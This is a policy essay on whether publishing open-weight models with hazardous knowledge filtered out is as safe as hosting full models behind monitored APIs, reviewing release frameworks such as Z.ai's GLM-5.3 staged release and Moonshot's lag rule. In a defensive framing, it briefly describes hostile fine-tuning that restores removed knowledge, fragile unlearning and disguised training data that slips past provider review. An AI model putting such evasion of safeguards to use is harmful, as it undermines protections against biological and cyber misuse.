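Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its release leads to an epidemic that would kill ten million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, and the developer's tests would not have revealed the error. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

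A provider can make the same mistake about a hosted model, but it can correct the mistake later. Correction helps least when one successful misuse can cause the whole harm. Banning an account, for example, does not stop an epidemic that has already begun. To prevent such harm, the provider has to notice the project while somebody is still working on it.

Biological projects often give monitoring some time to work, because people have to order materials, run experiments and ask about the ones that fail. An attacker who needs only one answer from the model may leave nothing to notice. The third premise therefore favours the API to the extent that dangerous projects are slow and leave traces in the logs. If they are quick or need little help, the premise also counts against hosting the complete model.

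Keeping a model closed may also lead to deaths, because defenders can use open models. The companies that signed Microsoft's letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate new threats. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* gives a reason to expect this in computer security, which is that defenders have better access than attackers to the systems they protect.

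Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter in a statement three days later. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and is particularly worried about biology. A capable model might help somebody quickly weaponise a virus using widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed showed.

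Both sides of this dispute mainly discuss models with nothing removed. If a developer removes dangerous virology knowledge from a model before publishing it, the model becomes less useful both to attackers and to people preparing vaccines against an attack. The benefit to defenders is therefore a weak argument for publishing a model filtered for biology. It is a better argument in computer security, but a developer who wants to help defenders there has a reason to leave the knowledge in.

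### How much removal would be enough

The conclusion that no degree of removal is enough is false if taken literally, because a developer that removed everything from a model would publish a file of random numbers, which would be safer than any useful API. The complete model and that file are the two ends of a long series of models, each with slightly less knowledge than the one before.

Chang has used a similar series to argue that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. It starts with Michelangelo, and each sculptor after him is a little less creative than the one before, down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor. If one small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. By the same reasoning, a monitored API is comparable in safety to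 every model in the series, including one with only a little knowledge removed.

Some philosophers reject Chang's argument, and it would not help a developer find the point in the series where the two risks are equal. But if the argument is right, such a point exists, and the remaining questions are more practical. A developer needs to know whether a model at that point is still worth publishing, and whether anyone could tell that it was as safe as a given API.

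The two risks are sometimes easy to compare. Publishing a small model trained mostly on tax forms is safer than hosting a frontier model with known jailbreaks, and no plausible error in the estimates would reverse that ranking. The comparison is harder for a powerful general model that lacks knowledge of one narrow subject. Such a model can plan, program and read scientific papers, so a modest error in estimating how easily somebody could restore the missing knowledge might change which option is safer. The incomparability thesis is most plausible for models of this kind, which developers usually have in mind when they propose knowledge removal.

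### Disagreements about facts

Some of the public argument is about things researchers can measure, such as how long open models take to match closed ones. Interconnects, which defends open release, called it a "total blessing" that open models reproduce a closed model's abilities only after 6 to 18 months. The delay gives defenders time to use the new abilities before everyone has them. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a UK AI Security Institute finding that the gap in cyber capabilities was only four to seven months.

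According to Lawfare, that analysis compared Chinese models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, and Kimi K3 appeared to be significantly better than those Chinese models. British and American government testers still found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking. The size of the gap probably depends on the test, but the lower estimates weaken the case for relying on delay. A company that needs nine months to repair an old system would be safe if the gap were a year but exposed if it were five months.

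People also disagree about what restricting access achieves. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether it controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Much of the benefit may come from making use harder, since even a weak obstacle can stop novices. The case for restricting access is weaker when the feared attacker is a state, which can usually get the capability another way.

The removal of hazardous knowledge may not last. In the 2025 talk, Casper described filtering as a proof of concept and said that people can undo any safeguard in the weights "with enough work". Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant designs and unlearning, despite criticism of both, and want developers to invest more in them. These positions are compatible, because a safeguard that eventually fails may still be hard enough to break to be useful.

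Companies on both sides of this debate have commercial interests in it. Many of those that signed Microsoft's letter sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Anthropic's statement is less hostile to open models than its business might suggest. In it, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes a ban on the whole category. It also mentions modular training, which keeps hazardous knowledge in a removable part of the model, as a promising way to make open models safer.

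Amodei writes that whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing" instead of being decided in advance. He thus rejects the claim that the two risks can't be compared, which is reasonable for models that turn out to be weak. For a strong model, a test that finds no danger gives the developer only a lower bound on how dangerous the model is, and somebody still has to decide how much safety margin to require.

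### Disagreements about what to do meanwhile

People who agree on every number can still disagree about whether to publish a model. Suppose they all think hosting it would cause between 20 and 110 units of harm, most likely 60, and publishing a filtered version would cause between 5 and 400, most likely 40. Someone who goes by the most likely figure will publish, and someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome will host. Someone who averages over all the possibilities will probably host too, because even a fairly small chance of 400 units raises the average a lot.

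The signatories of Microsoft's letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before they publish an advanced model. If nobody has shown that a model is either harmful or safe, the first position favors publishing it and the second favors waiting.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* also argues for openness by default, with efforts to manage the uncertain risks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors could divert money from repairing vulnerable computer systems, and that tighter control could concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies. Even if a developer considers the comparison impossible, keeping the model closed is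 still a decision that carries these risks.

Interconnects takes a position between these defaults. It rejects a general ban and argues that relying on a single private company to secure essential infrastructure is untenable. But it concedes that hacking ability may be a "red line" beyond which publishing a model becomes "morally grey". It recommends keeping fears about open models specific, so that any limits apply to particular abilities. Knowledge removal would suit such limits well if developers could remove hacking ability as cleanly as they can remove documents about viruses.

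If the two risks are truly incomparable, neither arrangement is safer than the other and they aren't equally safe, so incomparability would not settle the matter in favour of the API. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that people can have good reasons for choosing between incomparable options. Those reasons can't come from a ranking of the options.

One such reason is that releasing the weights can't be undone, so hosting the model first lets the developer decide about release later. But this reason is weak unless the developer uses the time to test how well the removal of hazardous knowledge lasts.

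## How release rules treat the difference

A developer who hosts a model before publishing it has to decide when the hosting period should end. In 2026, three companies explained their rules for deciding this: Thinking Machines in July, Z.ai in August and again in a joint framework in November, and Moonshot in October. The rules are voluntary and are based on how dangerous the weights would be, or how much they would add to what people can already use. None requires the developer to compare the weights with the same model behind a monitored API.

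### Lower thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote the November framework for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), which makes the GLM models. The framework applies only to open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach the frontier. It covers misuse and accidents but not loss of human control over AI, because the team found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk.

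Tse and colleagues borrow two kinds of limit from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that the developer should strengthen its safety measures. The earlier framework relied on identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, and control over where the model runs. Publishing the weights removes all three, so Tse and colleagues treat an open-weight model as crossing a line at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

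Suppose the limit on a test of dangerous capability is 60 for a hosted model and 40 for an open-weight one. A developer whose model scores 50 may host it but not publish its weights. The developer then removes hazardous knowledge, and the score falls to 30. The open-weight limit, however, applies to the score after hostile fine-tuning, so the developer may publish the weights if fine-tuning raises the score only to 35, but not if the score reaches 45.

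This is a sensible way to give credit for knowledge removal, since it counts only the part that survives tampering. But these numbers are invented, and Tse and colleagues give no figure for how much lower the open-weight limit should be. They also let that limit change as society's defences improve. Two developers could therefore follow the framework in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

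After testing, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that somebody has uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take extra measures. The developer may limit access to vetted people, widen it in stages, or keep the model behind an API while deciding about the weights.
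- **Red:** The model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

A provider can keep a hosted model in the yellow zone for years, because the measures that make the risk tolerable stay in place. Many of those measures end when the developer publishes the weights, so before then the developer must alter the model, new tests must show that the risk is lower than it seemed, or outside defences must improve. A month without incidents on an API is weak evidence that any of these has happened.

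Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, though "not a complete defense", and want developers to combine it with others. They rate unlearning much lower, citing work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. But their advice on filtering is inconsistent. When they discuss the risk that remains after release, they write that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies. A reviewer who took that literally would give a filtered model no credit, even though its missing knowledge also stays missing after release until somebody restores it.

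The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with others. A developer whose model exceeds the closed frontier should test it most intensively and bring in outside auditors, while one whose model is well below the frontier can do much less. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the thresholds periodically because many small increases in risk can add up. This partly answers the complaint that each release raises the baseline for the next.

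### Two weeks between GLM-5.3 and its weights

Z.ai had already tried staged release with GLM-5.3, and Tse and colleagues use it as their practical example. On 14 August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains over the previous version to further training of the same base model, during which hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected.

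Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights on 28 August. ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons. This is a change in practice, but Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote the framework together, so neither is an independent judge of the release.

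Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is built into the weights, and none of these measures removes hazardous knowledge. The delay could therefore make the hosted GLM-5.3 considerably safer while changing the downloaded version little. Fasano and colleagues judged after the release that the model lacked meaningful safeguards against misuse, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

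The two weeks could still have been useful for testing, because Z.ai could have withheld the weights if the tests had shown an unacceptable danger. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation didn't publish its own assessment until 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. An earlier assessment was possible in principle, since the center had tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published it.

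Two weeks is also a short time for defenders. A software company can patch an urgent flaw in a few days, but its customers may take months to install the patch. Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview about five months before Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. So some of the protection that GLM-5.3's release needed came from another company's staged release, which Z.ai did not control.

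The licence also requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). This makes some sense because few people can run the model themselves, so hosting companies are a good place to put controls back. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the minimum as 217 GB and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. But the condition covers only the largest companies, which are probably the most likely to have controls already, and a criminal who wants a careless host can use a smaller one.

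### Hosted fine-tuning and other halfway steps

Z.ai moved from an API to open weights in one step. Thinking Machines describes a longer route, in which a developer first gives a limited group API access, then opens a monitored API to everyone, then offers hosted fine-tuning, and may eventually publish the weights. Thinking Machines itself sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service.

A customer of such a service sends in training examples and chooses how training runs, including the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). The provider trains the model on its own computers and keeps the adapted weights, and the customer uses the adapted model over the internet. A law firm could train a model on its own style of contract without holding a copy of the weights.

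The provider can still monitor use, maintain filters and cut a customer off. These controls matter a great deal for a model with hazardous knowledge removed, because a customer could try to restore that knowledge. If a customer fine-tunes the model on a large collection of virology papers, the provider may notice the papers before training starts or the customer's questions afterwards. If it misses both, it can delete the adapted model later. The restored copy never leaves the provider's servers, so the customer can't upload it for others to use.

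Hosted fine-tuning is still riskier than an ordinary API, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, because customers can do more to the model. An attacker might disguise the training data, or mix it with enough legitimate biology data that a reviewer approves it. A provider that serves many legitimate biologists will find this hard to police.

Thinking Machines thinks hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness. That is plausible for a small team adapting a model to a neglected language, but much less true for a hospital that can't send patient records to another company or a researcher who needs to examine the model's internal computations. Customers also still depend on the provider, which can raise its prices or withdraw the model they have built on.

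Other options between a monitored API and open release keep different controls and offer different benefits. Thinking Machines wants to give vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals, and Tse and colleagues suggest letting approved users download the weights.

| Arrangement | Controls the provider keeps | Benefits of openness that are lost |
|---|---|---|
| API for vetted partners | Identity checks, filters, logs, bans, patching and withdrawal | Nearly all of them, for everyone outside the group |
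| Public monitored API | The same, usually with weaker identity checks | Changing the weights, private local use, study of the internals |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same as a public API, plus inspection of training data | Private local use, study of the internals, independence from the provider |
| Access to internals for vetted researchers | Identity checks, and most other controls if the weights stay on the provider's machines | Everyday use by the public, and research by people the provider turns down |
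| Download for approved users | Identity checks and a contract | Use by anyone who lacks approval, and free sharing of modified versions |
| Published weights | None over existing copies | None |

Letting approved users download the model would suit the hospital best, because the records could stay on its own machines. But a single leak would make the model public. If each approved user has a 1% chance of leaking the weights or having them stolen, and these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. A developer can offer downloads to a few hospitals and laboratories, but can't safely offer them to every organisation with a good reason to want the model. Knowledge removal is a useful second defence here, because a leaked copy would at least lack the removed material.

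Thinking Machines compares these early stages to responsible disclosure in computer security, where a program's maker is told privately about a flaw and given time to fix it before others learn of it. The comparison holds as long as someone uses that time to make fixes. The company also wants the stages to move quickly, because what defenders learn from one model soon goes out of date. It recommends the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, but it has not yet settled what evidence should justify the next step or what should stop it.

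Inkling's developer based its own case for publishing the model on a comparison with existing open-weight models, not on knowledge removal. A developer could therefore complete all these stages without learning whether the published weights were as safe as the API it had been running.

### Moonshot's three-month lag

Moonshot AI also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API first, and promised the weights by 4 November, less than two weeks later. As Maier describes it, Moonshot doesn't want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and justifies this release by stating that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It isn't clear whether Moonshot means three months as a standing rule or only as a description of this model.

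One release rule would have the developer measure the hacking ability of the best closed model that was available to the public three months earlier. The developer could then publish a new open-weight model if it was weaker at hacking. Knowledge removal would count if it brought the model below that level, even if most of the dangerous skill remained, as it did in K3.1 Pro.

The argument for such a rule is that attackers have already had access to something better, and defenders have had three months to prepare. The claim about access is the weak point. As NIST notes, the government tests of Kimi K3 measured closed models with their safeguards off. An ordinary customer may be able to use only a small part of the hacking ability measured that way, while someone with an open model's weights can use all of that model's ability.

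Comparing the published model with older closed models can therefore give a different answer from comparing it with the developer's own API. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity, one number represents both what the published model can do and how much it helps an average misuser.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model public for three months, with safeguards off | 90 | 8 |
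| Published model, after knowledge removal | 70 | 10 |
| Complete version of the same model, with safeguards off | 80 | 100 |
| Share of misusers who get past the complete model's API | 5% | 20% |
| Average help through that API | 4 | 20 |
| Is the published model behind the older closed model? | Yes | No |
| Is it as safe as its own API version? | No | Yes |

Case A resembles the current situation in hacking. Several strong closed models already exist, so the new model passes the lag test, yet publishing it gives the average misuser more than 17 times as much help as hosting it. In Case B, a developer has made a sudden advance in a dangerous field and then removed most of the relevant knowledge from the model. The filtered weights are slightly ahead of anything public three months ago, so they fail the lag test, even though they would do less harm than the complete model behind a leaky API.

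Both tests are useful. A government that wants to know how much a release will add to existing danger should compare the model with others already available. A developer choosing between publishing a filtered model and hosting the complete one needs to compare the filtered model with its own API. Passing the first test does not show that a model would pass the second, although Moonshot's argument may give the impression that it does.

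A typical open-weight model would also meet a three-month rule without any knowledge removal. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap for hacking at four to seven months, though The Decoder reports that it was six to ten months at the start of 2025. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates a lag of 3 to 12 months across different capabilities. The rule would start to matter for an unusually strong model, or if the gap kept shrinking.

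Whether a model is behind can depend on the test. In Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software faults, against 83.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where the model has to exploit a fault, it scored 54.4%, more than 20 points below both. Its CyberGym lead over Claude Fable 5 is about 11 tasks out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. Even so, a company that wanted to publish its model could cite ExploitBench to call it well behind, while a critic could cite CyberGym to call it level. A lag rule needs an agreed test, preferably one that outsiders can run, unlike the internal test Moonshot used for its comparison.

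The mark also has no upper limit, since it rises whenever a company releases a better closed model. Suppose a provider releases a hosted model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, and its filters work well. Three months later, the lag rule would permit the release of an open-weight model with almost the same ability and no filters. Three months may be enough to repair important software, but nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. Moonshot states its principle only for hacking, and applying it to biology would be a mistake.

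### Meta, China and the European Union

Voluntary rules bind only the companies that adopt them. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company could judge a model too dangerous to publish while another published a similar one with minimal evaluation. They also found that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models that year without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. Without a public assessment, outsiders could not tell whether Meta had followed the framework, which did not commit it to publish one.

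Meta's current rules are in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still underdeveloped. That acknowledgment doesn't establish whether Meta would publish a model because the model lacked hazardous knowledge.

Tse and colleagues summarize how China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, treats open models. Model providers and open-source communities should develop shared rules, tell users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Their text refers to version 2.0 but their bibliography lists version 3.0, from September 2026, so their summary may not reflect the latest wording.

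None of the measures they describe gives specific credit for removing knowledge or requires a comparison with an API. Telling users about risks helps a company that wants to use a model responsibly, but a list of prohibited uses does much less to stop people who intend to ignore it. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes although their licence explicitly forbade this.

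The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor open weights after release, the Code puts more emphasis for open models on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the model. Data filtering would fit among those safeguards, but Özcan and colleagues don't describe the Code as giving developers any special credit for it.

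Tse and colleagues list further duties for openly licensed models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The developer must evaluate the model, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Incident reporting and cybersecurity achieve less once the weights are public, because the developer has no logs to search for incidents and no secret weights to protect.

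The European rules also apply to people who modify a model. Someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. Restoring dangerous virology knowledge to a filtered model could well be such a change. Regulators could then hold a company responsible for selling the restored version in Europe, but if someone uploaded the same file anonymously, they would have to identify that person first.
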